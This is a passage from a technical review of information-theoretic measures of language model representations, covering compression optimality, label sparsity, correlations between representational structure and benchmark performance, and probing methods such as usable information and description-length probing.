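*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) proves that this holds when the input completely determines the output. Otherwise, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby note, the frontier curves away from the line. Text clearly falls in the second case, since a passage rarely determines the next word.

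The example with "day" and "night" shows how large the gap can be. The second code in that table keeps all the useful information and nothing else, but its optimality is only 0.53 / 1 = 0.53. A code that records whether the word belongs to the "day" pair or the "night" pair, but gets this wrong 40% of the time, has a complexity of 0.029 bits and an expressivity of 0.0185 bits. Its optimality is 0.64, the highest any code can reach here, even though it is nearly useless. Both codes lie on or very near the true frontier.

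The frontier is steepest near zero, so a model can raise its optimality score just by carrying less information of every kind. Optimality is therefore not a neutral measure of distance from the frontier, and comparisons are safest between models with similar complexity.

The loose line helps Conklin and colleagues in one respect. No code can lie above the true frontier, and the frontier cannot lie above the line, so a correctly measured model close to the line would be even closer to the frontier. But if the next words are uncertain, the frontier probably lies well below the line, and no model should be able to get near the line. Values close to 1 are then a reason to check the measurement.

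Conklin and colleagues tried to compute the real frontier, using 300,000 sentences from C4 to estimate how often tokens follow one another. The calculation worked for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and ended where they expected, at the point where the code holds all the available information about the next token. They put this point at a complexity of 0.7 of the maximum, far above 0.15, the highest single-token complexity of any open-weight model. This shows where the frontier stops rising, but not whether it follows the line up to that point. In the "day" and "night" example, the frontier stops rising at an expressivity of 0.53 bits, which requires a complexity of 1 bit.

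### When the label leaves out context

The line is an upper limit only because of the data processing inequality, which requires that the vector depend on the output only through X. This is true when X is all the text so far, as *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (2019) notes for sequence models.

It fails when X is only the current token, because attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. Suppose a text consists of four equally common phrases: "open the door", "open a door", "read the book" and "read a book". The model predicts the third word from its vector at the second. The third word depends only on the first, so whether the second is "the" or "a" is irrelevant to the prediction.

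| | Keeps all four contexts apart | Keeps only "open" and "read" apart |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the next word | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the full context | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about the current word alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Optimality, full context | 0.5 | 1 |
| Optimality, current word alone | 1 | No finite value (1 / 0) |

When measured with the current word alone, the first model falls exactly on the line and looks optimal, even though it wastes half of its information on the choice between "the" and "a". The second model is optimal but falls above the line, which is supposed to be impossible for any code.

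So a point on the line has no special meaning when the labels are single tokens. A ratio near 1 shows only that the vectors carry about as much information about the next token as about the current one. That is still informative, but the change during training is more so, and interpreting it doesn't require the line. When complexity falls and expressivity does not, the vectors' general directions come to depend less on the current token but remain just as informative about the next. It would make sense for a model that predicts text to learn this.

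Longer labels reduce the problem because they leave out less of the context, but even four tokens are a small part of a 512-token window. Longer labels also have a separate problem.

### Labels that occur only once

Suppose that every input label and every output label in the sample occurs exactly once. Each label then has a single vector, and the estimated conditional entropy is just the average entropy of single vectors after soft assignment. Call this average h. It is the same whether the labels come from the input or the output, so

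I(X;Z) = H(Z) − h = I(Y;Z)

Optimality is exactly 1. This would be true of a good model, a bad one or one with random parameters.

Real samples contain both common and rare labels, but the same effect pulls the ratio towards 1. A label that occurs once always looks perfectly informative, so rare labels inflate both estimates. The inflation should be similar for the two estimates because input and output labels are largely the same strings. The four tokens after one position are also the four tokens ending at the position four places later, so a string that is rare as an output label is equally rare as an input label.

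If true complexity is 0.10 and true expressivity is 0.02, optimality is 0.2. If rare labels add 0.30 to both estimates, they become 0.40 and 0.32, and estimated optimality rises to 0.8.

Rare labels could explain several of the reported results. Longer labels are rarer, and models lie closer to the line when labels are longer. Some estimates with four-token labels cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise from sparse data. Rare labels could also explain why complexity and expressivity fall together when labels are longer. When most labels occur once, both estimates are roughly H(Z) − h, so any fall in the overall spread of the vectors lowers both, even if the vectors carry as much information about the context as before.

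Conklin and colleagues explain that joint fall differently. They argue that any stretch of text is an output at one moment and an input at the next, so inputs and outputs have nearly identical distributions, and a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. But a vector can be more informative about one variable than another even when the two have identical distributions. For example, a vector that records the previous four tokens perfectly might contain very little information about the next four.

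They do address the sparsity of long labels by leaving four-token labels out of their main comparisons, and their estimates for shorter labels begin to settle by 5,000 samples. This is reassuring for single tokens, since common tokens fill most positions in a text, but less so for three-token labels. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 samples repeats some rare strings but also adds many new ones that occur only once. The inflation can therefore shrink so slowly that an estimate looks settled while still far too high.

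### What shuffled labels would show

A control that randomly shuffles the labels among the positions and leaves the vectors unchanged could measure the inflation directly. Each label would still occur as often as before but would be unrelated to the vectors, so the true mutual information would be zero. Any mutual information still estimated would come from the sample being too small for the labels.

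In the imagined case, complexity and expressivity would both be about 0.30 after shuffling. Subtracting this from 0.40 and 0.32 recovers the true values of 0.10 and 0.02, and so the true optimality of 0.2. With real data, the correction would only be approximate. If a rare label has only one vector in the sample, but its vectors would lie close together in a larger sample, that one vector already gives nearly the right entropy, and subtracting the shuffled value corrects too much. The raw and corrected values would still give a useful range.

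The robustness checks Conklin and colleagues report do not include this control. It would take little compute, because the model needs to process the text only once and the shuffling affects only how the results are grouped. It should be run at every checkpoint, because the inflation depends on how widely the vectors spread, which changes during training.

If the shuffled values for three-token labels were close to zero, the objection about rare labels would fail, and the models' closeness to the line would need another explanation. If they were nearly as large as the real values, most of that closeness would come from the labels rather than the models. A stricter shuffling test would shuffle only the earlier tokens, among positions that share the same current token. This would preserve the information about the current token and show how much of the apparent information about context remains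 when the context is wrong.

Shuffling would probably change little for single tokens, because common tokens have thousands of vectors each. The fall in complexity at 7 billion parameters is therefore likely to remain under the control. The control is much more likely to undermine the claim that models come closest to optimal compression when the labels include more context.

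## Whether measured structure predicts performance

A measure of how a network organises its vectors is more useful if it also helps to identify which networks will do well on new inputs. But Conklin cites earlier work which found that, in some settings, no existing measure of a model's internals could predict its behaviour. Evidence on whether information-theoretic measures do better comes from ten runs of a small transformer, 25 versions of BERT and 47 open-weight language models.

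| | Ten transformers | 25 BERTs | 47 language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | Random seed | Random seed | Size, data, design and training |
| Text used to measure structure | CFQ training set | 10 million sentences from C4 | 10,000 samples from C4, and 10,000 from Tulu for preferences |
| Test of performance | Difficult CFQ test set | Two language tasks, after further training | Average of six benchmarks |
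| Strongest reported correlation | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The evidence consists of correlations, mostly Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means that the models rank in the same order by structure and by performance, and −1 means that the two orders are reversed. Each correlation has a p-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong if the two quantities were unrelated. The usual way of calculating the p-value assumes that the data points are independent.

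### Ten runs on CFQ

Conklin and Smith compared ten runs of their 128-dimensional transformer at the final step of training. Runs in which pairs of tokens were more disentangled were more accurate on the difficult test set (r = 0.65, p = 0.04). Accuracy also correlated with regularity for pairs, though less clearly (r = 0.61, p = 0.06). They suggest that tight, separate clusters for a word's different contexts may make the new contexts in the test set easier to decode.

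With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 extends from about 0.03 to 0.91, so the true relationship could be anything from negligible to very strong. There was also little difference in performance to explain. Accuracy averaged 7.6% and was below 10% even in the better runs. The reported margin of 0.4 points implies that a typical run was only about 0.6 points from the average.

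Conklin and Smith also say they report the values with the clearest effect on performance. There are ten possible correlations, nine from measuring regularity, variation and disentanglement for three sets of labels, and one from overall entropy. If no real correlation existed, ten independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰) of producing at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower. These tests overlap, which lowers that probability, but a p-value of 0.04 selected from such a set is still weak evidence. Both measures in the reported correlations rise when token pairs occupy their own regions, so the two correlations are not independent evidence.

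A dataset with larger differences between runs would be a much better test. In a separate project, Conklin used COGS, another set of sentences to translate into logical notation. Almost all the models scored above 99% on the ordinary validation set, but their accuracy on the difficult test set ranged from 10% to 70%. Across ten random seeds of a single set-up, accuracy ranged from 54% to 73%. Validation accuracy doesn't help choose between such models, so a measure of structure that could identify the good ones would be valuable.

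### Twenty-five BERTs and 125 scores

The BERT comparison has a strong design because the 25 models share an architecture, a training objective and training data, so differences in size or data cannot explain the results. Conklin measured each model's structure at the end of pre-training, on ordinary web text. The performance scores came after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a particular task. The MultiBERTs release includes five fine-tuned versions of every model for each task, which gives 125 scores per task.

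Conklin concentrates on two tasks from the GLUE collection. In SST-2, a model judges whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative sentiment, which single words often reveal. QNLI is an entailment task that requires a model to relate the meanings of two texts. The table gives all the correlations for both tasks. "Context" is the average for pairs and triples of tokens, and "proportion" is information proportion.

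| Measure | QNLI | p | SST-2 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall entropy | 0.04 | 0.66 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| Token proportion | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Context proportion | 0.41 | < 0.001 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| Token disentanglement | −0.02 | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.63 |
| Context disentanglement | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| Token variation | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.24 | 0.007 |
| Context variation | −0.02 | 0.83 | −0.20 | 0.03 |

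Models that used more of their entropy for context did better at entailment, and models that used more of it for single tokens did better at sentiment classification. This makes sense, but nine of the 14 correlations are not significant. Disentanglement of context, the best predictor of performance on CFQ, had no clear relationship with performance on QNLI and a negative one with performance on SST-2.

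The p-values are also too small. They match a sample of 125, which treats every fine-tuned model as independent. But Conklin measured structure only once per pre-trained model, and five models were fine-tuned from each, so the 125 models share 25 structure scores.

The effect is easy to calculate. For a sample of n, the p-value depends on

t = r √( (n − 2) / (1 − r²) )

When n is 25 instead of 125, t for the QNLI correlation of 0.41 falls from 4.98 to 2.16, and the p-value rises from below 0.001 to about 0.04. For SST-2, the p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.23.

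Keeping r the same is harsh, however. The proper analysis would average the five scores for each pre-trained model, which removes some of the randomness of fine-tuning and would probably strengthen a real correlation. If s is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between pre-trained models, the expected correlation after averaging is roughly

r / √( s + (1 − s)/5 )

| | As reported, n = 25 × 5 | Same r, n = 25 | After averaging, if s = 0.5 |
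|---|---|---|---|
| Context proportion and QNLI | r = 0.41, p < 0.001 | p ≈ 0.04 | r ≈ 0.53, p ≈ 0.007 |
| Token proportion and SST-2 | r = 0.25, p = 0.005 | p ≈ 0.23 | r ≈ 0.32, p ≈ 0.12 |

The QNLI result holds up fairly well on its own, while the SST-2 result probably doesn't. But the QNLI correlation is one of 14 tested. A simple correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 14, which gives 0.0036, and neither recalculated QNLI p-value is below that. The two tasks were also selected from GLUE, which gave Conklin more chances to find a pattern.

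The QNLI correlation is best treated as a hypothesis worth testing again. Van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia runs could be used for this, since they include ten seeds at each of five model sizes. A researcher could specify the measure and the task in advance, then check whether the correlation appears among the seeds of each size.

### Forty-seven language models

Conklin and colleagues compared finished models from six families, using average scores on six public benchmarks. The benchmarks test broad expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro), varied reasoning (BBH), competition mathematics (the hardest level of MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and instruction following (IFEval).

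| Measure | Correlation with average score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 | 0.006 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 | 0.575 |
| Optimality | 0.52 | < 0.001 |
| Preference information | 0.76 | < 0.001 |

The first three measures use single tokens as labels. Optimality, the ratio of expressivity to complexity, also correlated positively with performance when the labels were longer. Better models had a smaller share of information about single tokens and larger shares about pairs, triples and four-token sequences. Conklin and colleagues measured all of this on general web text, without any benchmark questions.

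Optimality, a ratio of two quantities, predicts performance better than either quantity alone. According to Conklin and colleagues, this links the simplest representation at a given level of expressivity to the one that generalises best. The data are consistent with their interpretation, but a model can also raise the ratio by carrying less information of every kind.

It is less obvious why information about the *next* token should be the standard for a model that people use for many other purposes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) raises this problem for the information bottleneck in general. The theory defines an optimal code for a specific target, but a general-purpose model has to answer questions that nobody knows in advance. A later question may depend on exactly the detail that doesn't help to predict the next word. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a model with higher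 optimality will do better on benchmarks, and the correlation between the two has to be judged on the data alone.

### Preference information

The strongest predictor, preference information, uses a different kind of label. It comes from *preference data*, in which each prompt has two replies, one that raters preferred and one they rejected. Conklin and colleagues pass the replies through a model, label the resulting vectors as preferred or rejected, and calculate the mutual information between vector and label.

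The calculation pools the vectors from all the replies instead of comparing the two replies to each prompt, so any average difference between preferred and rejected replies can contribute, including differences of style. Suppose 60% of the vectors in preferred replies come from bulleted lists, compared with 40% in rejected ones. If the two groups of vectors are equally large, knowing whether a vector comes from a list provides 0.03 bits about preference. A model could score higher by representing lists distinctly, even if it represented nothing about the quality of a reply.

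Conklin and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models before and after *post-training*, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give replies that people like. Post-trained Llama models consistently had more preference information. Gemma 3 showed the same effect, but earlier Gemma releases showed no significant pattern. Complexity changed very little. They conclude that pre-training produces the broad compression and that post-training changes what the compressed representations contain.

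In the essay for general readers, Conklin describes a larger change, where post-training reorganises the whole compressed space around preference and pushes out information that matters only for continuing text. The small changes in complexity fit the more modest account better, but they can't rule out a reorganisation, since a model could rearrange its vectors while keeping the same amount of information about tokens.

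Post-training might also explain why the results for instruction following differ from those for the other benchmarks. IFEval tests instruction following with about 500 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a word count or a keyword. Optimality did not predict IFEval scores (r = 0.07, p = 0.631), but preference information did (r = 0.39, p = 0.004). Conklin and colleagues suggest that knowledge and reasoning depend on how well a model compresses its training data, whereas instruction following depends on what post-training adds.

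This is plausible, but the contrast is not very firm. If the 47 models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap considerably, at about −0.22 to 0.35 for optimality and 0.12 to 0.61 for preference information. Preference information also predicted instruction following less strongly than it predicted the average of all six benchmarks, the opposite of what we would expect if it mainly measured the effects of post-training. A likely reason, offered by Conklin and colleagues, is that raters of the Tulu data often preferred the more relevant or more correct reply. A capable model may separate preferred from rejected replies simply because it can tell good answers from bad ones. In that case, preference information predicts performance because it partly measures ability.

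### Size, family and age

The correlations for optimality and preference information are strong enough to remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A more serious problem is that the 47 models differ in many ways at once.

Size is the most obvious alternative explanation. Larger models usually score higher on benchmarks, and they also devote more of their entropy to context. Conklin and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations as well, with the number of parameters as a covariate. They print these above their plots, while the discussion in the text relies on the ordinary correlations. A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that a third variable, here size, can account for:

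r(structure, score | size) = (r − ab) / √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

Here r is the ordinary correlation, a is the correlation between structure and size, and b is the correlation between size and score. If a and b were both 0.6, controlling for size would lower the correlation for optimality from 0.52 to 0.25, which would not be significant with 47 models. The correlation for preference information would fall only from 0.76 to 0.63. If a and b were equal, each would have to be about 0.72 for size to explain the optimality correlation completely, and about 0.87 for preference information. Size is therefore a much greater threat to the result for optimality than to the one for preference information.

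Controlling for parameter count doesn't control for age. Developers train newer models on more text, filter it better and put more work into post-training, so a recent small model can outperform an older large one. Any feature of representations that has changed over the years will then correlate with performance, whether or not it contributes. These invented figures show how misleading this can be:

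| Model | Optimality | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 0.45 | 22 |
| Older model B | 0.55 | 18 |
| Newer model C | 0.65 | 37 |
| Newer model D | 0.75 | 33 |

Within each generation, the model with higher optimality does worse. Across all four, the Spearman correlation is 0.6.

Like the fine-tuned BERTs, models from the same family are not fully independent, because they share data, methods and usually a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Treating each family as a single observation would leave a sample of six, and correlations of 0.52 and 0.76 would then have p-values of about 0.29 and 0.08. The effective sample size is somewhere between six and 47, the total number of models, because models within a family still differ a good deal. Tokenizers also affect the measures directly. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same passage into fewer, longer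 tokens, more of which are rare, so two families can differ in complexity partly because their token labels differ.

There are two good ways to deal with these problems. One is to fit the relationship on five model families and use it to rank the models in the sixth, repeating this for each family in turn. This would test whether structure predicts performance in models that were not used to find the pattern. The other is to test whether adding structure improves predictions based on simpler variables, such as model size, release date and the amount of training text.

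The most important of these predictors is the model's loss on the same passages. A model produces its next-token predictions in the same pass as its vectors, so calculating the loss takes almost no extra computation. In OLMo2 7B, optimality rose as the loss levelled off, so the two may contain much of the same information. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, so models with different tokenizers can be compared by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage. If optimality did not predict benchmark scores among models with equal loss, it would be of little use for choosing between them, though it would still describe their representations.

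### From prediction to cause

A measure can predict performance without identifying its cause, so the correlations can't establish Conklin's claim in the essay that compression is the reason language models generalise so well. Nothnagel and Geiger also found that networks with less information about their inputs generalised worse more often than they generalised better.

The score itself cannot be the cause. Consider a network whose next layer multiplies each vector z by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Add the same constant vector c to every representation, and subtract Wc from the bias:

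W(z + c) + (b − Wc) = Wz + b

The output for each input stays the same, so performance does too. But if the vector c is long, soft entropy estimates of mutual information fall almost to zero. If structure causes good performance, the cause must therefore be an underlying arrangement of the vectors that these estimates normally track.

To test whether structure affects performance, a researcher has to change the structure and see whether performance changes. Conklin raises the possibility of doing this in the thesis and presents a training method that rewards an update on one example if it also helps with similar examples. The method improved generalisation for two architectures on two datasets. But the project predates the measures of structure, and its results cover only the models' behaviour, so they don't show whether the representations became more regular or disentangled.

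*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* treats language modelling as the problem of minimising the entropy of a model's representations without making its predictions worse. Its training method acts on that entropy directly, switching between learning and compression. This lowered GPT-2's prediction loss and improved generalisation by 35% on a multiplication task whose test problems differed from the training problems.

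This is better evidence for a causal role than any of the correlations. However, it concerns matrix-based entropy, which does not use labels, so it does not directly support the claims about context or preference information. The switching also changes training, so the result still needs a comparison with a method that switches in the same way but applies a penalty unrelated to entropy.

Soft entropy would allow a similar experiment for the measures that use labels. A researcher could copy a small transformer partway through training on COGS and continue training each copy with a modified objective:

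loss − λ I(token pair; Z)

A positive λ rewards the network for encoding information about token pairs, a negative λ penalises it for doing so, and a λ of zero gives ordinary training. Another set of copies should use the positive λ with the pair labels reshuffled in every batch, to show the effect of the extra term alone. The calculation should subtract the average vector first, because otherwise shifting all of a copy's vectors together could change its score.

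After training, the researcher would take copies with equal training loss and compare their accuracy on the difficult test set. If information about pairs helps a network generalise, accuracy should be higher with a positive λ than with zero and lower with a negative λ, while the shuffled labels should make little difference. If the information changes as intended but accuracy does not, something else probably produced the correlation.

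## Usable information: what a limited reader can extract

Entropy measures describe how a feature organises the vector space. A rival approach measures how much of the feature a reader with limited abilities could recover from a vector, regardless of how the space is organised. This suits neural networks because each layer can perform only one kind of calculation on the vectors it receives.

Shannon's mutual information counts everything that a reader with unlimited computing power could work out, which for exact vectors is usually everything about the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for next-token prediction, give every prompt a different vector at the last position, except at a negligible set of parameter values. The paper also reports about five billion comparisons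 between the vectors of 100,000 prompts, with no matches.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the vectors in one layer of GPT-2 Small, without error. It works through the prompt one position at a time, running candidate tokens through the model until one produces the right vector. This requires a copy of the model and the vectors at every position. The last vector alone also identifies the prompt, but they have no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computing the answer efficiently, since only one answer is correct. Mutual information does not depend on how hard that computation is.

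### Limiting the reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit into the definition. Let Z be a vector and X its label. Let 𝒱 be the set of functions that the reader may use, each of which turns a vector into a probability for every label. Then:

H_𝒱(X|Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(x|z) that any f in 𝒱 can reach

I_𝒱(Z→X) = H_𝒱(X) − H_𝒱(X|Z)

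H_𝒱(X) is the same minimum for a reader that does not see the vector. The difference, I_𝒱, is the *usable information*, also called 𝒱-information. The reader must be free to ignore the vector, so usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information equals the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the quantity the reader is trying to predict.

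Suppose a sender has an order to transmit, which is either 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait", with equal probability. The sender picks a random key digit, flips the order if the key is 1, and transmits the result followed by the key. A spy intercepts both digits.

| Order | Key | Transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 01 |

The transmission determines the order, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But a reader that can only compute a weighted sum of the two digits and turn it into a probability does no better than guessing, so the usable information is 0 bits. Decryption replaces each transmission with a single digit, 1 if its two digits differ and 0 if they match, from which the same reader can extract the full bit.

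Xu and colleagues make this argument with RSA, a cipher that a reader with unlimited computing power could break using only the public key. Under the data processing inequality, decryption cannot increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing can make existing information more usable without creating any. Similarly, a simple reader may get much more out of a deep network's middle layer than out of the input sentence.

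Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error. For many families of readers, this bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, even when the vectors are long.

Cells and reference points also limit the reader, who learns only which cell the vector is in but can compute anything from that. With usable information, the reader sees the exact vector but is limited in what they can compute from it.

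### How strong should a probe be?

Researchers usually estimate usable information by *probing*. They freeze a network, train a probe to predict a label from the network's vectors, and test the probe on new vectors. The probe's average log loss on the new vectors estimates H_𝒱(X|Z). For example, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) estimated that English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe trained on BERT's vectors had an average log loss of 0.23 bits, so it extracted 3.38 bits.

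The central dispute is over how powerful the probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues want the strongest one available, because they treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. If q stands for the probe's predictions, then:

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − H_q(X|Z)

The shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true label probabilities from the probe's predictions. A better probe reduces the shortfall, so a weak probe only underestimates what the vectors contain.

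This reasoning has an awkward consequence, which they draw themselves. If no two sentences share the same vectors, the vectors Z determine the sentence S. The data processing inequality then applies in both directions:

I(X;S) ≥ I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;S)

If a network keeps sentences distinct, its vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score from every such network, including an untrained one, and that score would measure a property of English rather than of the network.

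Real probes are not perfect, as experiments by Pimentel and colleagues on eleven languages show. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, because they also identify the word. Yet the estimates for BERT were higher in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with the BERT probe and 0.23 with the fastText probe. The researchers had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but the estimates still reflected what was easy to learn from the available data. They conclude that future work should define *ease of extraction* rigorously, and mention usable information as a possible attempt.

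Others prefer weak probes, because a strong one may learn the task itself instead of finding structure in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this using vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every context, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

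| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. The large probe's selectivity of 4.5 means only that its accuracy is poor evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech. It cannot mean that the vectors lack this information, because all three probes predict parts of speech from them about equally well.

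Control tasks are also flawed, because the random tags depend only on the word and the vectors usually identify the word. A probe that reads the vectors well will therefore do well on the control too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. It ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, although another test had suggested the opposite. Pimentel and colleagues also object on principle, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

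Controls work better when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which vectors from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into a model. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors at the same position. Performance is measured by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. At the main layers, all 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is too large a gap for position alone to explain.

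### Measuring the effort

*Description-length probing* avoids choosing between weak and strong probes by counting how much data a probe needs as well as how well it ends up doing. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them in blocks, using as few bits as possible. For the first block, she spends log₂ K bits on each label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on what Bob has received, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain after every block. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is the *online code length*:

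L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two equally common kinds, split into blocks that end at the 100th, 500th and 1,000th label. With one network's vectors, the probe learns the task from the first 100 examples and afterwards needs 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 40 + 50 = 190 bits. With another network's vectors, the probe learns nothing until it has 500 examples, for a total of 100 + 400 + 50 = 550 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so a test of final performance could not distinguish the networks.

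Voita and Titov repeated the random-tag comparison on ELMo. Layer 0 has one fixed vector per word, and layer 1 adds context.

| | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |

In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, since a word's random tag is the same in every context. But the probe needs far more data to learn the random tags, and their code is about 1.75 times as long. The code was longer for random tags with all ten probe designs tested, although accuracy was higher on random tags with eight of them.

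The method also clarifies how much of a score comes from training. In one experiment, ELMo's trained word vectors were kept, but all the weights above them were replaced with random ones. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy in layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The word vectors alone needed 462 kilobits. Random weights therefore accounted for 168 of the 270 kilobits that the trained layer 1 saves over the word vectors, presumably because even a random layer mixes in information from neighbouring words.

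Code length still depends on the type of probe, the block sizes and the amount of data, so it is only useful for comparisons in which these stay the same. Subtracting the bits the final probe would need to encode all the labels leaves the extra bits used during learning, which come to 90 for the easy vectors in the example and 450 for the hard ones. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a similar subtraction in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to estimate how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. There, a high value is good because it means the learner can learn a lot from the data.

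### A probe shaped like part of the network

In all these methods, the researcher chooses the reader. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) instead base the reader on the network itself. To find out how much information a component could extract, they train a probe with the same architecture as that component.

They apply this to attention heads, the units that compute attention weights. A head multiplies the vectors at positions i and j by two matrices, K and Q, and scores the pair by a dot product:

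score(i, j) = (K zᵢ) · (Q zⱼ)

A softmax turns the scores into weights. The probe computes weights the same way but with new matrices, trained to give high weights to pairs of words linked in the sentence's syntax tree. The tree for an average English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained transformer. A more restricted probe, which uses the same matrix for K and Q, extracted at most 23 bits.

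An attention-shaped probe partly answers the complaint by Conklin and colleagues that probing is "removed from the models' representations themselves". It shows what the network's own parts could extract from the vectors, though not what they actually extract or how the vectors are laid out. None of BERT's existing heads produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. Each head may capture only part of the tree, or BERT may not use most of this syntactic information.

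### How much of its input a layer preserves

A reader can also try to recover a layer's input instead of a label. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine networks trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. These are convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For every layer, they collected one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the layer's output. They then tested the decoder on 8,000 more patches:

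recoverability = R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the patches)

For filters larger than one pixel, seven of the networks had a recoverability close to 1.0 in their first layer but only 0.1 to 0.4 in their last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it ended at 0.79.

Recoverability depends less on a layer's depth than on how much the layer has to compress its input. Four layers of ResNet50 each turn 1,152 numbers into 128, but their recoverability is 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The inputs to the layer with 0.85 vary in about half as many directions as the inputs to the others, so its 128 outputs can capture more of the variation.

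Spiridonov and colleagues also measured each layer with random weights on the same patches. Averaged over layers, the trained weights preserved slightly less of the input than the random ones in eight of the nine networks. The difference (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.006 in ResNet18. In about half of the networks it was smaller than 0.01, which they consider too small to distinguish from the decoder's effect. Because random filters of the same shape lose about as much detail, the low values in deep layers are weak evidence that training causes a layer to discard it. Entropy-based measures need the same baseline, which a checkpoint saved before the first training step can provide.

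The values are lower bounds, because larger decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input. They can also rank filters differently from mutual information. In simulations with a little added noise, the trained filters in two ResNet18 layers carried less mutual information about their input than random filters but allowed better reconstruction. Mutual information counts every direction that the filters can resolve, even if the inputs hardly vary along it. R² gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so it can almost ignore a feature that changes the input only slightly.

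### A feature that barely moves the vectors

Soft entropy can also miss information carried by small differences between vectors, but a linear probe can use those differences. For example, suppose four vectors are equally common: (1, 0.05), (−1, 0.05), (1, −0.05) and (−1, −0.05). The label is the sign of the second coordinate. A linear probe can predict the label perfectly by giving that coordinate a large weight, so the usable information is 1 bit.

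For soft entropy, use reference points at the four compass points and a temperature of 0.5. Averaging the shares for each label gives:

| Label | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.394 | 0.116 | 0.394 | 0.095 |
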